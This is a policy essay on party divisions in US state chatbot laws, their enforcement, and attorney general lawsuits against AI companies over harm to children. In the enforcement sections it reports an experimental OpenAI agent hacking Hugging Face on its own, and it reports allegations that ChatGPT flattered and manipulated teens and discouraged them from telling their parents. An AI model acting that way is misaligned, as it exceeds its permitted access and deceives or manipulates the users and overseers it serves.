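Broad algorithmic discrimination bills have done badly almost everywhere. Dozens of them failed in 2025, according to Brennen and colleagues, and in 2026 Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law. Dawson and colleagues name four states that considered bills closely modeled on Colorado's. The bills in Georgia, Iowa and Maryland died in committee, and the one in Illinois was still in committee when they wrote. Republicans control Georgia and Iowa, but Democrats control Maryland and Illinois, so Republican opposition can't explain all of these failures. Business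 opposition or doubts about the Colorado model may have persuaded some Democrats.

### Final votes on seven laws

Floor votes on chatbot laws are usually less partisan than the laws' sponsorship. All seven sponsors of California's SB 243 were Democrats, and LegiScan's *CA SB243* labels it a "partisan bill", but it passed the Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1. Democrats held only 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so at least three Republicans must have voted yes there. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, called the support bipartisan.

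Oregon's chatbot bill, SB 1546, had no sponsor. FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* shows that the Senate president had it printed under a rule that implies neither support nor opposition. A count of sponsors would not assign the bill to either party, but the House passed it 52 to 0. Washington's HB 2225 had one Republican, Carolyn Eslick, among its 28 cosponsors, so the looser of the two NYU measures would count it as bipartisan, but it met more Republican opposition than the Oregon bill.

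The table gives votes for those three laws, as well as for a California law on frontier models and three older laws from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The Washington and Oregon records list the yes votes by name but not by party, so the party counts for those states come from matching names to party membership. The counts for the other laws are estimates from the vote totals and the number of seats each party held, assuming that every no vote came from a Republican. Where some members did not vote, the estimate is a range. In the California Senate, for example, Republicans held ten seats. If all three votes against SB 243 were Republican, between three and seven Republicans voted yes, depending on how many of the four absent senators were Republicans, and the index is between 0.30 and 0.50.

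| Law and subject | Chamber | Total vote | Republican votes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019), court risk scores | House | 60–0 | all yes | 0.00 |
| | Senate | 33–0 | all yes | 0.00 |
| Colorado SB 169 (2021), discrimination by insurers | House | 41–23 | 0 or 1 yes, 23 no | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| | Senate, first passage | 21–14 | 1 yes, 14 no | 0.93 |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021), reporting applicants' race | House | 112–5 | 39 or 40 yes, 5 no | 0.11 |
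| | Senate | 43–11 | 2 to 7 yes, 11 no | 0.61 to 0.85 |
| California SB 243 (2025), companion chatbots | Assembly | 59–1 | 0 to 19 yes, 1 no | 0.05 to 1.00 |
| | Senate | 33–3 | 3 to 7 yes, 3 no | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| California SB 53 (2025), frontier models | Senate | 29–8 | 0 to 2 yes, 8 no | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| Oregon SB 1546 (2026), companion chatbots | House | 52–0 | all yes | 0.00 |
| | Senate | 28–2 | 10 yes, 2 no | 0.17 |
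| Washington HB 2225 (2026), companion chatbots | House | 74–21 | 16 yes, 20 or 21 no | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| | Senate | 43–5 | 13 yes, 5 no | 0.28 |

A lopsided vote can be a misleading sign of bipartisan support. The California Assembly voted 59 to 1 for SB 243, but 20 of the 80 members did not vote, and Republicans held exactly 20 seats. From the total alone, anywhere from none to 19 Republicans could have supported the bill.

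The two California laws offer the most informative comparison because both put new duties on AI companies and the same 40 senators voted on them two days apart in September 2025. SB 243 had the support of at least three Republicans. SB 53 passed 29 to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025), with at most two Republicans in favor if its opponents were all Republicans. Republican support may have differed by only a vote or two, but opposition rose from three votes to eight. A general Republican dislike of regulating business can't explain that change. Either protecting children made SB 243 easier to support, or the duties in SB 53 were harder to accept.

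Oregon's vote also suggests that Republicans will accept more than mild chatbot rules. The Oregon law lets a person who suffers a real loss sue the operator for the larger of that loss or $1,000 per violation, according to PolicyRisk's *Oregon SB 1546*. The accounts of how AI becomes a party issue would predict a split over a remedy that strong, yet no House Republican voted against the bill, and ten of the 12 Senate Republicans voted for it. *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary* (Hart, 2026) shows that Senator Linthicum, one of the two who opposed it, had also cast the only no vote in committee.

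Votes in Washington show that Oregon's pattern doesn't hold in every state. FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* lists votes by name and shows that more House Republicans opposed the final bill than supported it. Most Senate Republicans voted for it. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) confirms the vote totals. Both chambers voted on the same final text, so its provisions alone can't explain the difference. Republican support in the House grew from 13 votes in February to 16 in March, after the Senate had amended the bill. The amendments may have won over a few members, but most of the House opposition remained.

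Republican resistance to chatbot rules may be weakening in California. SB 300, which would amend the state's 2025 law, SB 243, passed the Senate 38 to 0 in January 2026, for an index of 0.00, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*. Three senators had opposed SB 243 four months earlier. But SB 300 adjusts a law already in force, which is easier for a skeptic to support than a new law.

The chatbot laws score between 0.00 and 0.57 where the range is narrow enough to be useful. The Colorado discrimination law and the California frontier law both score at least 0.80. This order fits the expectation that child safety would divide the parties least, but the sample is small, and all the recent laws in it come from Democratic legislatures. Votes in the eight Republican states with new chatbot laws would better test whether Democrats support Republican versions as readily.

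### Republican divisions that votes can hide

A party-difference index treats each party as a unit, so a division within one party can easily look like a division between the two. If all the Democrats in a chamber vote for a bill and the Republicans split 30 to 30, the index is 0.50, which looks like a moderate party split although the only disagreement was among Republicans.

Florida Republicans split over AI regulation in 2026. The AI Bill of Rights championed by Republican governor Ron DeSantis passed the Senate but failed in the House, though Republicans controlled both chambers. Looking at only one chamber would suggest that the state's Republicans were united for or against AI regulation. A list of enacted laws would not show the split, because the bill did not pass.

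Some of the pressure on state AI bills comes from outside the legislature. The White House sent a letter opposing an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative in Utah. The administration, also Republican, wanted fewer state rules than Fiefia did. If pressure like this persuades a chamber's leaders not to schedule a vote, there is no roll call from which to calculate an index.

A recorded vote does not always show the argument that led to it. A group of Republican US senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but in July the Senate rejected a ten-year ban 99 to 1. The index for that vote is close to 0. Five months later, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws, and Republican state legislators again had to choose between his policy and their own bills.

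## What Republican and Democratic chatbot laws require

Republican and Democratic chatbot laws mostly require the same things of companies. They differ more in who can sue a company and how much it might have to pay. Who can sue also affects how political enforcement can become, because when only the attorney general can sue, enforcement depends on whether the attorney general chooses to.

### From two states to fourteen

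Brennen counted chatbot laws in two states in 2025, both Democratic, and in eight Republican and six Democratic states in the first half of 2026. The count includes laws that are only similar to those on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists only ten states with new laws in 2026: six Democratic (Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington) and four Republican (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska). Nebraska's legislature is officially nonpartisan, but Republicans hold most of its seats.

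The other Republican laws in Brennen's count are probably narrower. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists two that may be among them. Tennessee banned companies from advertising an AI system as a mental health professional, and Wyoming made it a felony to distribute an AI system that intentionally promotes self-harm.

Which states came first also depends on how a chatbot law is defined. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts five states with chatbot laws in 2025, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah to California and New York. Republicans controlled New Hampshire and Utah, so the party was not simply following the Democrats.

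The two parties also sponsored these bills in unusually even numbers. Of 98 chatbot bills the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking in early 2026, Democrats had introduced 53 percent and Republicans 46 percent. For all AI bills in 2025, the ratio was about two to one.

### The shared core

All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, including the 2025 laws in California and New York, require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. All twelve also require a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which must refer them to help such as a crisis line. Most make the protocol a condition of offering the chatbot in the state, so a company that offers a chatbot without one breaks the law even if no one is hurt.

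Ten of the laws add protections for minors, usually including limits on sexual content and on features that keep a child talking, such as rewards. The two without them, New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's, are both Democratic.

A state's governing party is a poor predictor of the details of its chatbot law. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Georgia and Washington both include eating disorders in their crisis protocols and require hourly reminders to minors that the chatbot is not a person. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon all require companies to do more for users who keep showing signs of crisis.

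Democratic laws differ from one another. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California's 2025 protections for minors apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, while Oregon's also apply if the company has reason to believe it. Connecticut's law is stricter than both. Most states require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent harmful conversations with minors, but Connecticut forbids offering a minor a chatbot that could foreseeably have them. A company that tried hard to prevent such conversations and failed would therefore have a weaker defense in Connecticut than in most other states.

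Some of the similarity across party lines comes from shared wording, evidently because legislators worked from a common template. Colorado's Democratic legislature and the Republican ones in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska all regulate a "conversational AI service", and all four ban giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage them to use it more.

Companies may have helped write such model bills. As McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, technology companies have been trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their main products. Matching texts are therefore limited evidence of agreement between the parties, since legislators in different states may have heard from the same lobbyists. But each legislature had to decide that chatbots were enough of a problem to justify a law.

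### Age checks, parents and scope

The Republican preference for strict age checks and parental oversight is harder to see in the laws that passed. Only two of the twelve, from Democratic Colorado and Republican Georgia, require companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where a chatbot might generate sexual content, and the effort required depends on the risk. The Future of Privacy Forum had listed the Georgia bill among those requiring age verification, so legislators may have softened it before it passed.

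Nebraska requires tools that let parents manage a child's account, with extra tools for children under 13, according to PolicyRisk. Connecticut and Hawaii also require parental tools. The parties may have disagreed more sharply over bills that failed. In Arizona, where Republicans control the legislature, Democratic governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a chatbot bill that the Future of Privacy Forum had listed as requiring parental consent or monitoring. She may have vetoed it for reasons other than that requirement.

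The strongest pressure to check ages now comes from a Democratic state, New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second chatbot law on October 28, 2026. The law bars companies from offering twelve categories of "unsafe" features to minors or to anyone whose age the company has not checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A company that checks no one's age must therefore remove the features for everyone.

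Republican states also have some of the broadest definitions of a chatbot. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) finds the widest scope in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover publicly available services that mainly simulate human conversation, whether or not they were designed as companions. Oregon's law applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A general-purpose assistant that never asks how the user feels would probably fall under Idaho's law but not Oregon's. The breadth of the Republican laws suggests that they are not merely weaker versions of Democratic ones.

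### One violation under four laws

Suppose a thirteen-year-old tells a companion chatbot on ten different days that she wants to hurt herself. The company knows her age but has no system for detecting such messages, so the chatbot never mentions a crisis line. She gets worse, and counseling costs her family $3,000. The legal consequences depend on the state. The Democratic examples here are Oregon's law and New York's 2025 law, and the Republican ones are Nebraska's law and New Hampshire's 2025 law. Assume all four are in force.

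In Oregon, the family could sue, but it would have to show that the company broke the law and that the girl suffered a loss or injury as a result. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), it could recover its actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and the court could make the company pay the family's lawyer. The law doesn't define a violation, so the family would get the $3,000 it lost if the missing protocol counts as one violation, or $10,000 if each of the ten days counts. The attorney general has no role under this law, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, though companies must still obey the state's other laws.

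In New York, only the attorney general could act under the 2025 law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The state would have to show that the company offered a companion without the required protocol, but not that the girl was hurt. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day, or $150,000 for those ten days. Civil penalties normally go to the state, so the family would have to seek compensation under another law.

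Nebraska's attorney general could also sue over the missing protocol. According to Orrick, the penalty is at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. AI Law Wiki's *Nebraska LB 1185 Conversational AI Safety Act 2026* reports that an earlier version of the bill let only the attorney general enforce it, including by suing on behalf of injured people. If the final law works the same way, the family might be compensated, but only if the attorney general took the case.

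New Hampshire lets the child, a parent or the attorney general sue, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. But a company is liable only if it knowingly directed a communication to a child, intending to encourage self-harm or certain other dangerous acts, so failing to mention a crisis line would not violate the law. Even if the chatbot had urged the girl to hurt herself, the family would have to prove what the company knew and intended, which would be hard if nobody there wanted the chatbot to do so. In this case, New Hampshire's private right of action would probably help the family less than Nebraska's law, if Nebraska's attorney general was willing to sue.

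### Do Republicans rely on attorneys general and Democrats on consumers?

In May 2026, the news service MLex reported that Republican-led states were relying on attorneys general to enforce their chatbot laws, while Democrats were turning to consumer lawsuits (Miller, 2026, *Chatbot bills passed by US states diverge along political lines*). States do tend to divide this way, but there are exceptions.

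The table covers New Hampshire and the twelve states with companion chatbot laws. "Uncertain" means that Orrick's tracker gives the penalty without identifying who can sue.

| State | Party in control | Who can sue | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon | Democratic | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
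| Washington | Democratic | Injured people and the attorney general | Set by the consumer protection statute |
| New York | Democratic | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day (2025 law) or $25,000 per violation (2026 law) |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii | Democratic | The state; private suits uncertain | Set by consumer protection statutes |
| Rhode Island | Democratic | Uncertain | Up to $15,000 a day |
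| Nebraska | Republican | Attorney general | At least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator |
| Georgia | Republican | Uncertain | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Idaho | Republican | Uncertain | $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if greater |
| Iowa | Republican | Uncertain | Actual damages or up to $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator |
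| New Hampshire | Republican | Child, parent or attorney general | At least $1,000 per violation |

Three of the eight Democratic states clearly let users sue, compared with one of the five Republican states. The Democratic count would rise to six if Colorado, Connecticut and Hawaii also allow private suits. Those three states treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, which consumers can often sue over under state consumer protection statutes. But a legislature can let only the attorney general enforce a particular duty, as Colorado did in its 2026 law on automated decisions. Rhode Island's law has the same daily penalty as New York's 2025 law, so it is probably enforced the same way.

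New York is the most important Democratic exception because it has twice chosen enforcement by the attorney general. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the office's remedies under the second law could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

Tennessee might be a second Republican exception. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that the state enacted SB 1493, which would make it a felony to train AI to provide emotional support and let people sue for $150,000. Yet Orrick's October 2026 tracker lists no such law. Engine, which lobbies for startups, also calls Oregon's chatbot law the first with a private right of action, although California's came a year earlier. SB 1493 should not count as enacted without better evidence.

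Penalty caps may separate the parties more clearly. Three of the five Republican states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cap penalties at $500,000 per operator, though in Idaho actual damages can exceed that limit. Orrick lists no such cap in any of the Democratic laws. Half a million dollars is a small cost for a large AI company, so the capped laws may deter such a company less than their long lists of duties suggest.

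### Relying on an elected official

If only the attorney general can enforce a chatbot law, a family cannot force the state to act on its complaint. The office may have few staff, other priorities or a reason to avoid a fight with a donor. A new attorney general can also stop enforcing the law without any change to it. Under a private right of action, the family needs only a lawyer to sue, and a company would find it harder to dismiss the case as a campaign stunt.

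An attorney general can shape what a chatbot law requires as well as choose which cases to bring. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on what counts as "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with minors. The law did not require the attorney general to issue any rules, according to Tobey and colleagues. Under the proposal, the attorney general would consider factors such as how well a company had tested and monitored its product. A successor could apply the same wording more strictly or leniently.

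Georgia's Republican legislature passed a chatbot law that takes effect in July 2027, several months after a Democrat takes over as attorney general. If that office is responsible for enforcing the law, it would be hard to describe vigorous enforcement as one party imposing its agenda on the other.

Republicans did not invent the reliance on attorneys general, though. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes private suits as a departure from earlier broad AI laws, which relied mainly on attorneys general. Public enforcement also has advantages, since an attorney general can demand a company's internal documents before suing and, under laws like New York's, can act before a child is hurt.

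### The case against private suits

Engine argues that private rights of action raise costs and invite bad-faith claims against small companies. A startup with users in a dozen states could face a separate set of rules in each, and settling even a weak claim may be cheaper than disproving it.

Vague wording makes this worse. JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* warns that businesses could trigger Oregon's law without meaning to. Another legal analysis, *Oregon SB 1546: The First Chatbot Law With Real Teeth*, calculates that if a court counted each message as a separate violation, a company could owe tens of thousands of dollars to a single user and tens of millions in a class action. It compares Oregon's law to Illinois's biometric privacy law, which led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements.

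These are serious objections, but Oregon's law has some protection against the worst outcomes. A plaintiff must show an actual loss or injury, so a user who merely missed a reminder should not have a case. The law also defines a companion narrowly. The fixed $1,000 is useful because few lawyers would otherwise sue an AI company over a small loss. The real problem is the number of violations, which legislators could solve by defining "violation" or capping total damages. But a $500,000 cap would do little for a startup, which could go bankrupt long before reaching it.

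People can still sue over chatbots when a chatbot law bars private suits under it. By early 2026, plaintiffs had filed 13 cases over chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Most of the plaintiffs were parents of children who had harmed themselves or tried to. A private right of action mainly gives such families a clearer legal duty to cite and a minimum award.

### California adds risk assessments and audits

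California has since moved from requiring disclosure toward preventing harm. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and submit to an independent child safety audit. The attorney general receives a summary of the audit within 30 days, and the company must publish a shorter one within 90 days.

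Under SB 1119, a negligent violation can cost a company up to $5,000 and an intentional one up to $15,000. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, but only over certain parts of the law. This is a sensible compromise because it lets an injured child sue without waiting for the attorney general, while protecting companies from private claims over every paperwork error.

The audits could also make enforcement less dependent on politics. After a bad audit, an attorney general can cite an outsider's findings to justify suing, and will have to explain any decision to ignore them. No Republican state in the table requires comparable audits, so they may become the next difference between the parties.

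### Did federal tolerance steer the states?

MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* argues that the executive order's exception for child safety laws "paved the way" for red and blue states to regulate companion chatbots. Republican legislators had reason to prefer a subject that the order left to them. In February 2026, the White House sent a letter opposing the Utah bill, which it called "an unfixable bill", according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026).

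The timing only partly supports this argument. California, New York, New Hampshire and Utah passed chatbot laws before the December 2025 executive order. Democratic states passed many more chatbot laws in 2026 than in 2025, though they had much less reason to seek Trump's approval. The lawsuits over children's deaths and injuries are a simpler explanation for why both parties acted. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many of the new bills closely followed the complaints in those suits.

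It is also unclear whether the risk of losing federal money deterred states from passing AI laws. The executive order raised the possibility of withholding federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. By July 2026, states that had passed AI laws that year had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, compared with $921 million for states that had not. The difference could suggest that states with the most to lose were cautious, but Brennen calculated that adding California to the first group would reverse the pattern, and California has since passed several AI laws.

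Federal tolerance probably mattered most in Republican states, and it may have affected which AI bills legislators spent time on more than their desire to protect children. Congress could still override the state laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee has unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which could set a national standard for companion chatbots.

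## Attorney general letters and lawsuits over chatbots and children

Attorneys general have so far acted mostly under general consumer protection and privacy statutes, which let them act before the new chatbot laws were in place. Republicans and Democrats have signed letters to AI companies about children roughly in proportion to the number of attorney general offices each party holds. Republicans filed nine of the 11 state lawsuits over chatbots and children listed below.

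### Actions since August 2025

The table includes two related matters that involve some of the same officials and companies. One is the sexualized images that people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The other is a July 2026 incident in which an experimental OpenAI system, acting on its own, hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

The party counts come from matching each signer's state to the party of its attorney general at the time. The District of Columbia counts as Democratic, and the territories are listed separately. For two actions only the total is available, so the table gives the smallest possible number of signers from each party. For example, the January 2026 letter to xAI had 35 signers, so at least six must have been Republicans even if every Democrat and every territory signed.

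| Date | Action | Party of the attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | Letter to a dozen AI companies about sexual conversations with children | 24 Republicans, 18 Democrats, 2 territories |
| December 2025 | Letter to Character.AI and others about "delusional" outputs | 21 Republicans, 18 Democrats, 3 territories |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | Republican |
| January 14, 2026 | California opens an investigation into Grok images | Democrat |
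| January 23, 2026 | Letter to xAI about Grok images | 35 signers, at least 6 Republicans and 3 Democrats |
| June 1, 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Republican |
| June 12, 2026 | New York serves a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition | 42 members, at least 13 Republicans and 10 Democrats |
| August 2026 | Letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident | 15 Republicans |
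| August 2026 | Alabama opens its own investigation of the incident | Republican |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI separately | 7 Republicans, 1 Democrat |
| October 14, 2026 | Notice to the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy | 19 Republicans, 21 Democrats |
| November 16, 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident | Democrat |
| November 17, 2026 | Oregon sues OpenAI over harm to children | Democrat |

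Two Democrats and two Republicans led the August 2025 letter. It responded to internal Meta documents that allowed the company's AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2025). The letter also went to Meta's competitors, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, and warned them that they would answer for knowingly harming children.

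In the December letter, the attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or feed their false beliefs. They also warned of civil and criminal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers who defend companies in such cases. The leaders were again split evenly by party, with Republicans from Pennsylvania and West Virginia and Democrats from New Jersey and Massachusetts. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* lists the states that joined them.

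These coalitions had a different purpose from Missouri's letters about how chatbots ranked presidents, which came from one Republican office.

### Signing a letter and filing a suit

Attorneys general commit to very little by signing a letter. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the August 2025 letter for the coalition, noted that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. A lawsuit, by contrast, takes lawyers, money and years of work, and the state can lose.

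Signing the August letter was a poor guide to which states would sue. Of the 42 states that signed, eight (19 percent) have since sued a chatbot company over harm to children. Of the eight that did not sign, three (38 percent) have sued: Kansas, Montana and Oregon. Kansas signed neither of the 2025 letters. These are too few states to infer that non-signers are more willing to sue, but the figures are a reason not to treat a signature as a measure of an attorney general's commitment.

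The lawsuits also lean Republican. Republicans held 27 of the 50 state attorney general offices for nearly all of 2026, so they would have filed about six of the 11 suits if party made no difference, but they filed nine. A random draw of 11 states would include nine or more with Republican attorneys general only about 4 percent of the time. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Utah has also sued Snap, which runs Snapchat, over claims that its chatbot contributes to social media addiction. Utah's attorney general is a Republican too, so adding that case to the 11 would make the lean slightly stronger.

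But the calculation treats the eight October suits as eight separate decisions, although the states coordinated them. Counting the group once leaves four decisions, too few to establish a party difference: two by Republicans (Kentucky and Florida), one by a Democrat (Oregon) and one by a mostly Republican group.

Democrats may also have been pursuing OpenAI by subpoena. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's Democratic attorney general, Letitia James, served the company with a subpoena on June 12 on behalf of the coalition of 42. An office that expects to receive OpenAI's internal documents has good reason to wait for them before suing. If that explains the imbalance, more Democratic suits should follow.

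Several states had been investigating Character.AI since a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide and had found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. When the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections for children and for users' private conversations in any sale. The notice was not a lawsuit, but the coalition reserved the right to challenge the sale, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) from the Illinois Attorney General's Office.

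The notice came on the same day as the October suits against OpenAI. Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas and West Virginia, four of the eight states that sued that day, also joined the notice. The attorneys general who sued were mostly Republican, while those who joined the bankruptcy notice were evenly split between the parties.

### The October complaints

Republicans filed seven of the eight suits, for Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and Arizona's Democratic attorney general filed the other. That gives the issue "a notable partisan cast", according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called the group bipartisan, which is also accurate but less informative, since it includes only one Democrat.

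The main allegation is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the evidence the states cite. OpenAI rated its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13. According to the complaints, it promised to devote more of its computing power to safety research but did not. The states also cite whistleblowers who say the company knew of the dangers and rushed out new models with too little testing.

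The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding paranoia. Some are much less serious, such as poor tax advice.

This theory has worked before. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, the company knew otherwise. A judge later added $567 million in other relief. Platformer calls that case the template for the suits against OpenAI. Seven Republicans adopted the legal strategy of New Mexico's attorney general, who is a Democrat.

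Deception is also easier to prove than a product defect in one way, because the state can concentrate on what the company said and knew instead of having to show that the design caused the injury. OpenAI could therefore lose even if a jury is unsure whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

The states also allege that OpenAI fostered dependence by designing ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate human feelings so that they would trust it and keep using it. Arizona alleges in its complaint that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

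The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without adequately checking which users were children. These complaints differ because the states have different privacy laws. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that Montana's law bars companies from using design features that significantly increase a minor's use of a product without consent. A chatbot that flatters a teenager into staying longer could violate that law even if OpenAI never said anything false. Arkansas sued under its own law on children's and teenagers' privacy and also claimed negligence, public nuisance and defective design. Nebraska sued under two consumer protection statutes and a newer law on designing online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

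The complaints also cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident as evidence that its agents can commit computer crimes. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. Arizona treats this testing as a matter of deception, alleging that OpenAI failed to secure the isolated environments where it tests agents and then hid the resulting hacks from consumers.

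The claims about an agent's attack on another company stray furthest from ordinary consumer protection. A parent who relied on ChatGPT's age rating is a typical victim of deceptive advertising, but it is less clear how the attack deceived someone using ChatGPT for homework. In its version of the claim, Arizona at least identifies something consumers were not told.

The states are seeking remedies that go well beyond ChatGPT's behavior with children. They want civil penalties, the deletion of data and changes to the product. Some also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

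A court order against self-improving models would be much stricter than the frontier model laws in California and New York. Fifteen attorneys general had already made a similar demand in August, when they told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack until it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that all of them were Republicans. Three months later, California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the same incident to force the company to change its business practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

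The enforcement record does not fit the pattern of votes on state bills, which had suggested that the dangers of advanced AI were becoming a Democratic issue. Republican attorneys general may be more willing than Republican legislators to restrain AI companies. Demanding a strict remedy in a complaint is also easier than voting for one, since a judge will decide whether the state gets it.

### Republican and Democratic complaints compared

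Iowa's Republican attorney general and Arizona's Democratic one sued the same company on the same day, which makes their cases the closest pair. Both complaints allege false assurances of safety, manipulation of users and inadequate control of AI agents. Arizona's five counts also cover unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. Iowa's complaint emphasizes harm to older residents, which can trigger higher penalties under state law. That difference has more to do with those penalties than with party.

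Arizona titled its announcement *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Nebraska's Republican attorney general, Mike Hilgers, used nearly the same headline, with "Nebraskans" in place of "Arizonans".

The similarity of the complaints is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the states did not reach eight independent conclusions about OpenAI. The complaints do show that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, a Democrat, was willing to make allegations that seven Republicans were also making.

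Florida and Oregon are a better test, since neither belonged to the October group. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and named Altman personally as a defendant (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The complaint cites the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of the chatbot by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University.

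Oregon's Democratic attorney general, Dan Rayfield, is suing OpenAI for $2.035 billion. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has given children instructions for suicide, written suicide notes and made vulnerable children emotionally dependent, and links the chatbot to violence by children. Oregon's new chatbot law gives the attorney general no role, so the suit presumably relies on other state law.

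The two complaints describe much the same harms, including suicide, violence and dependence on the chatbot, and both accuse OpenAI of telling families that a dangerous product was safe. Florida also asks the court to bar OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit.

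Democrats and Republicans also use similar language. Rayfield, a Democrat, accused OpenAI of "putting profits ahead of children's safety". Bird, a Republican, said that it was making money by hurting children and using them as "lab rats". Florida's complaint, also brought by a Republican, blames the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes".

The clearest difference is that some Republicans also praised AI and said the United States should lead in it. Hilgers said that the country "must win the race for artificial intelligence" but that companies could not deceive customers in their rush for market share (Adams, 2026, *Nebraska Attorney General sues OpenAI, creator of ChatGPT, for harming children*). West Virginia's JB McCuskey predicted that AI would cure cancer and help the military, and said American AI would be both better than China's and safe for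 children. These Republicans may have wanted to reassure voters, or the White House, that they did not oppose the industry. Florida's complaint, also from a Republican, offered no such reassurance.

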